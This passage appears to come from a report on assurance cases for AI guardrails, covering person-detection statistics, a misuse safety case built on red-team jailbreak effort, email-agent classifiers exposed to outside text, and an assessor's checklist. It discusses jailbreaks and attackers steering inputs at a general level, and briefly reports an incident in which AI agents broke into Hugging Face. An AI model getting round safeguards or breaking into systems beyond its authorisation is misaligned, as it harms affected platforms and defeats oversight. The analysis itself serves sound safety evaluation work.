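The closest published work to the warehouse example is *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. It describes ceiling cameras that watch a robot arm, which must stop when a person approaches but keep working when a driverless vehicle does. On a deliberately difficult set of images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%.

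Their target was performance level b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They reasoned that a detector that misses a person in one frame with probability 0.2518 would miss them in nine consecutive frames with probability 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the target.

This compares a probability per person with a rate per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm, the same figures give 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, four times the limit, and the system would need eleven frames instead of nine. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar mismatch when it compares the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models with railway limits per hour. The models do fall short of those limits, but calculating by how much requires a demand rate.

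Kurzidem and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation requires the frames to be independent, which is a more serious problem. Their examples of missed people include someone tying a shoe and someone hidden behind a box they are carrying, and both would look much the same for far longer than nine frames. If one person in 100,000 is invisible to the detector in every frame, ten people an hour produce 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, which is ten times the limit. Adding frames won't reduce that rate.

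They treat the result as one step in a longer development and add a conventional motion detector as a fallback. That is a more promising argument than the nine frames, although the detector would miss someone lying unconscious and still on the floor.

### A case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) deals with deliberate attackers. In it, a hypothetical developer claims that an AI assistant with safeguards keeps the expected harm from one kind of misuse below a threshold. To support the claim, the developer estimates how much work the safeguards add for an amateur who wants the assistant's help, which doesn't require a miss rate.

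Members of a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Suppose a plan needs 100 answers, which an amateur could get in 20 days from an assistant without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the amateur has the same chance of success after 80 days as they would have had after 20 days without safeguards. Experts estimate how many people would persist that long, and the developer uses their estimate to calculate the remaining risk.

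The case also covers the period after release. The red team keeps searching for weaknesses, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous one within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so the one-month deadline was short enough.

Against an attacker, measuring effort makes more sense than treating each attempt as an independent trial. But Clymer and colleagues note that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm, and with the email agent one request is enough. If the company takes a month to correct its classifier, the passport number will already have leaked. Much of the evidence at the bottom of their tree is also expert judgement, including judgements about whether the requests are representative and whether the risk model's assumptions are cautious. They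 call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases for advanced AI more generally. They argue that these cases tend to justify a release on the grounds that tests found no problems, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development. Makers test engines against bird strikes, but only as one step among many. Clymer and colleagues partly answer this objection by continuing to test after release, although their safety case starts from a finished assistant.

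A case written after everyone has decided to launch can end up merely confirming the decision, which safety engineers call paper safety. One protection is the British principle, recommended by Feakins and colleagues, of reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the warehouse can halve its encounters by moving a walkway over a weekend, it should do so even if the vehicle already meets its target.

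### Both examples in one table

Once the brakes' share is deducted, a camera that is the vehicle's only detector may miss at most 7 people in 100 million. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 43 million encounters without a miss, or 21 years for a fleet of fifty vehicles. The network may be good enough, but nobody can show this before the network is obsolete, so the assessor has to reject the assurance case.

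| System | Target | Design credit | Test evidence needed | Remaining gap | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle, camera alone | 7 misses in 100 million people | None | 43 million encounters without a miss | The test takes 21 years | Refuse |
| Vehicle, camera or scanner can stop it | 3.5 misses in 100,000 people | Scanner catches 99% of the camera's misses; fences cut encounters to two an hour | 86,000 encounters without a miss; scanner catches 300 out of 300 people the camera missed | Staged cases may differ from real ones; new staff and clothing | Approve for the tested site only |
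| Vehicle, scanner stops it for any object | 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the whole chain | Camera has no safety role | Scanner's certificate; measured stopping distance | People above or below the scanner's field | Approve once the layout closes that gap |
| Payment cap and revocation | No violations | Code checks the condition exactly | Proof of the rule; tests of the code | Clock, amount field and other routes to the bank | Approve |
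| Email, no outside text read | 2.2 misses in 10,000 violating emails | Review catches nine in ten of what gets through | 13,700 violating emails without a miss; review catches 29 out of 29 that the classifier missed | Staff wrote the test emails | Approve until the expiry date |
| Email, outside text read | The same | None proven against attackers | Red-team results only | No upper limit on the miss rate under attack | Refuse automatic sending |

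If a safety-rated scanner only backs up the camera, the vehicle's assurance case needs evidence about both. If the scanner stops the vehicle for every object, the camera needs no target, but the vehicle stops more often. Then, if the scanner fails dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour and the controller and brakes add 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, well within the limit.

For the agent, the last three rows are exact, statistical and unsupported, respectively, following Ray's boundaries. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls exact checks symbolic guardrails and learned ones neural guardrails. It favours symbolic guardrails where a business needs guarantees, but notes that each enforces only a specific class of requirements.

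The company can turn the unsupported row into an exact one. Code can record whether the agent has opened any text from outside the company during a task. If the agent has, the gate blocks every email to an unapproved recipient until an employee releases it. This is Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file, except that an employee can release the email. A customer-service agent reads outside mail in nearly every task, so the rule would create a lot of work for employees, and the company would need fixed templates to keep that work manageable.

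### A safety manual for a guardrail

A light curtain comes with a manual that lists the conditions under which its rating holds. The nearest equivalents for a guardrail are the system cards, announcements and research papers that AI laboratories publish about their models. These include Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its announcement of the earlier Fable 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also described Astra's safeguards before its release, in a post about preparing the model.

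The table sets a possible manual for the email guardrail beside the closest statements from these laboratories.

| Item | Email guardrail | Closest laboratory statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | Personal data, under labelling guide 3 | *Constitutional Classifiers*: written rules on what is permitted |
| Versions | Agent 7, classifier 4, threshold 0.31 | Anthropic: updated safeguards for Fable 5.1 |
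| Miss rate | At most 2.2 in 10,000, at 95% confidence | *Constitutional Classifiers++*: serious vulnerabilities found per thousand red-team queries |
| False-alarm rate | At most 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence | Anthropic: Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| Limits of use | English only; no outside text | *Constitutional Classifiers*: false alarms on 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set |
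| Attackers | No protection claimed | Anthropic: no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 |
| Response time | Two seconds, then block | OpenAI: monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity |
| Safe state | Email stays unsent | Anthropic: a less capable model answers instead |
| Periodic test | One planted email an hour | OpenAI: a retrospective test against a known incident |
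| Expiry | Any listed change, or 30 June 2027 | OpenAI: card amended six days after publication |

An engineer can't multiply any figure in the right-hand column by a demand rate to get leaks per year. Fable 5's 5% counts every session in which the safeguards acted, rightly or wrongly, and leaves out sessions in which they should have acted but didn't. The vulnerability rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is useful for comparing systems that have had different amounts of testing. The paper counts only queries from testers whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so that harmless queries don't dilute the rate. But queries, like hours of red-teaming, aren't independent demands. OpenAI's earlier report of four misses in 309 unsafe conversations is closer to what the manual needs.

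Comparisons with an older model don't establish a rate either. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, and OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

The two chemistry figures show why a manual should state the limits of use. A company that makes cleaning products might rarely notice the classifier, while a research chemist might have a quarter of their questions blocked. An average over all traffic would mislead the chemist. The researchers found that larger classifiers gave fewer false alarms on such questions at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink.

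OpenAI's retrospective test concerned the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company believes its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That may well be right, but the test amounts to one planted case whose answer everyone knew. OpenAI is more cautious in the amended Astra card, where it says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

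The laboratories have a reason not to publish everything, because a table of miss rates by topic would show attackers which topic the classifier misses most often. They could still give the figures to an assessor in confidence and publish the assessor's conclusion. Their classifiers are built for a different task from the email guardrail, so the company would have to measure its own miss rate even if every laboratory published a complete manual.

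### Whether guardrails should have integrity levels

A buyer comparing two guardrails today has to compare one supplier's trigger rate with another's vulnerability count. A graded scale would give both suppliers the same thing to prove. Feakins and colleagues think equivalents of safety integrity levels could be useful for advanced AI. Laboratories already set their own levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. An industry standard for particular hazards would make it clearer what a developer has to achieve. Feakins and colleagues also mention that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

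The strongest reason against a scale is that it would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A SIL 2 relay behaves much the same in any dry cabinet, but the chemistry classifier's false-alarm rate was seventeen times higher on one set of questions than on another. A guardrail labelled "level 2" might meet that level for one customer's mail and miss it by a factor of ten for another's.

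Attackers make this worse, because a single published jailbreak can make a level 2 guardrail ineffective overnight. Updates also complicate testing. In the case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found weaknesses. This is sensible security practice, but each tested version is replaced after a day. Requiring a full test before every update would leave known weaknesses open for longer, while exempting updates would assign the level to untested software.

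A scale of failure rates therefore seems premature for guardrails that judge meaning. It would be more honest to grade the evidence. The top grade could go to conditions that code checks exactly, the middle grade to miss rates measured on enough demands from the customer's own use, and the lowest to results from artificial cases or red teams alone. Resistance to attack would need a separate grade, as it has in the IEC 62443 security standards. These grades would show a buyer how much is known about the guardrail's failure rate, though not the rate itself.

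### Who should assess

The people who built the system should not decide whether it passes. In the SMIRK project, three of the authors met and concluded that two of the system tests had passed. That is reasonable for a research demonstrator but unacceptable for a truck that drives among workers. IEC 61508 requires more independence as the potential harm increases, starting with a separate person, then a separate department, then a separate organisation. If EU law requires a notified body for the vehicle's detector, that body will be the independent assessor. No comparable rule covers the email agent, so its customers may have to require an outside assessor in their contracts.

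Money can undermine a formal separation. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-team members large sums for bypassing the safeguards and would bar them from holding shares in the developer. Their hypothetical developer also avoids training on the team's attempts, except through its routine patching, so that the safeguards don't become good at stopping only those testers. An assessor has a similar conflict of interest if their next contract depends on this approval. Paying them the same fee whether they approve or refuse removes only part of that conflict.

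An independent assessor can still depend on the developer's data. If the assessor reruns the company's 13,700 test emails, the results will repeat any labelling mistakes in them. Drawing and labelling 300 fresh emails can't confirm a miss rate of 2.2 in 10,000, but it would probably expose a labelling error that affects 1% of emails. The assessor therefore needs access to live traffic, the misses and the fault logs, and must be free to choose cases.

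The work also requires expertise in both functional safety and machine learning, which few people have. A functional safety engineer will notice that a brake test is missing but may accept the assumption that nine frames are independent. A machine learning specialist may question that assumption but overlook the missing test.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a duty holder who either accepts it or spends more to reduce it. The assessor advises the duty holder and should be able to record a refusal, which the duty holder can override only in writing and under their own name.

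### The assessor's questions

The order matters because an early failure can make the later answers irrelevant. For example, checking the statistics of a test is pointless if nobody has decided what miss rate would be acceptable.

| | Question | Answer that should stop approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What harm follows if the rule stays silent, and who decided how often that may happen? | Nobody did, or the figure comes from a benchmark. |
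| 2 | Could exact code check the condition, or a stricter version of it? | The designers never considered it. |
| 3 | What counts as a demand, and do two people agree on real cases? | A demand is whatever the classifier flags. |
| 4 | Which versions and operating conditions does the claim cover, and how does the system notice that it has left them? | The model provider can change the model without notice. |
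| 5 | How many demands were in the test, where did they come from, and how many did the classifier miss? | The supplier has only an accuracy figure, or collected the demands with the same classifier. |
| 6 | Does the miss rate apply to a whole encounter or task? | It is a rate per frame or per step, raised to a power. |
| 7 | Which people or kinds of case does the classifier miss most often? | Nobody has measured them separately. |
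| 8 | How often do the other safeguards catch what this classifier misses? | The supplier multiplied the two overall miss rates. |
| 9 | Who gains from a miss, and can they influence the input? | An attacker can, and the only evidence is that a red team found nothing. |
| 10 | How long does it take to reach the safe state, and what happens if the classifier crashes? | The action goes ahead, or the safe state comes too late. |
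| 11 | What is the false-alarm rate at the tested threshold, and who can change the threshold or switch the rule off? | The two error rates come from different thresholds, or an operator can bypass the rule without leaving a record. |
| 12 | Who would notice a miss in service, and how soon could they stop the system? | The company would learn of it from the injured person or the customer. |
| 13 | When does the approval end, and who has to renew it? | It has no end date. |
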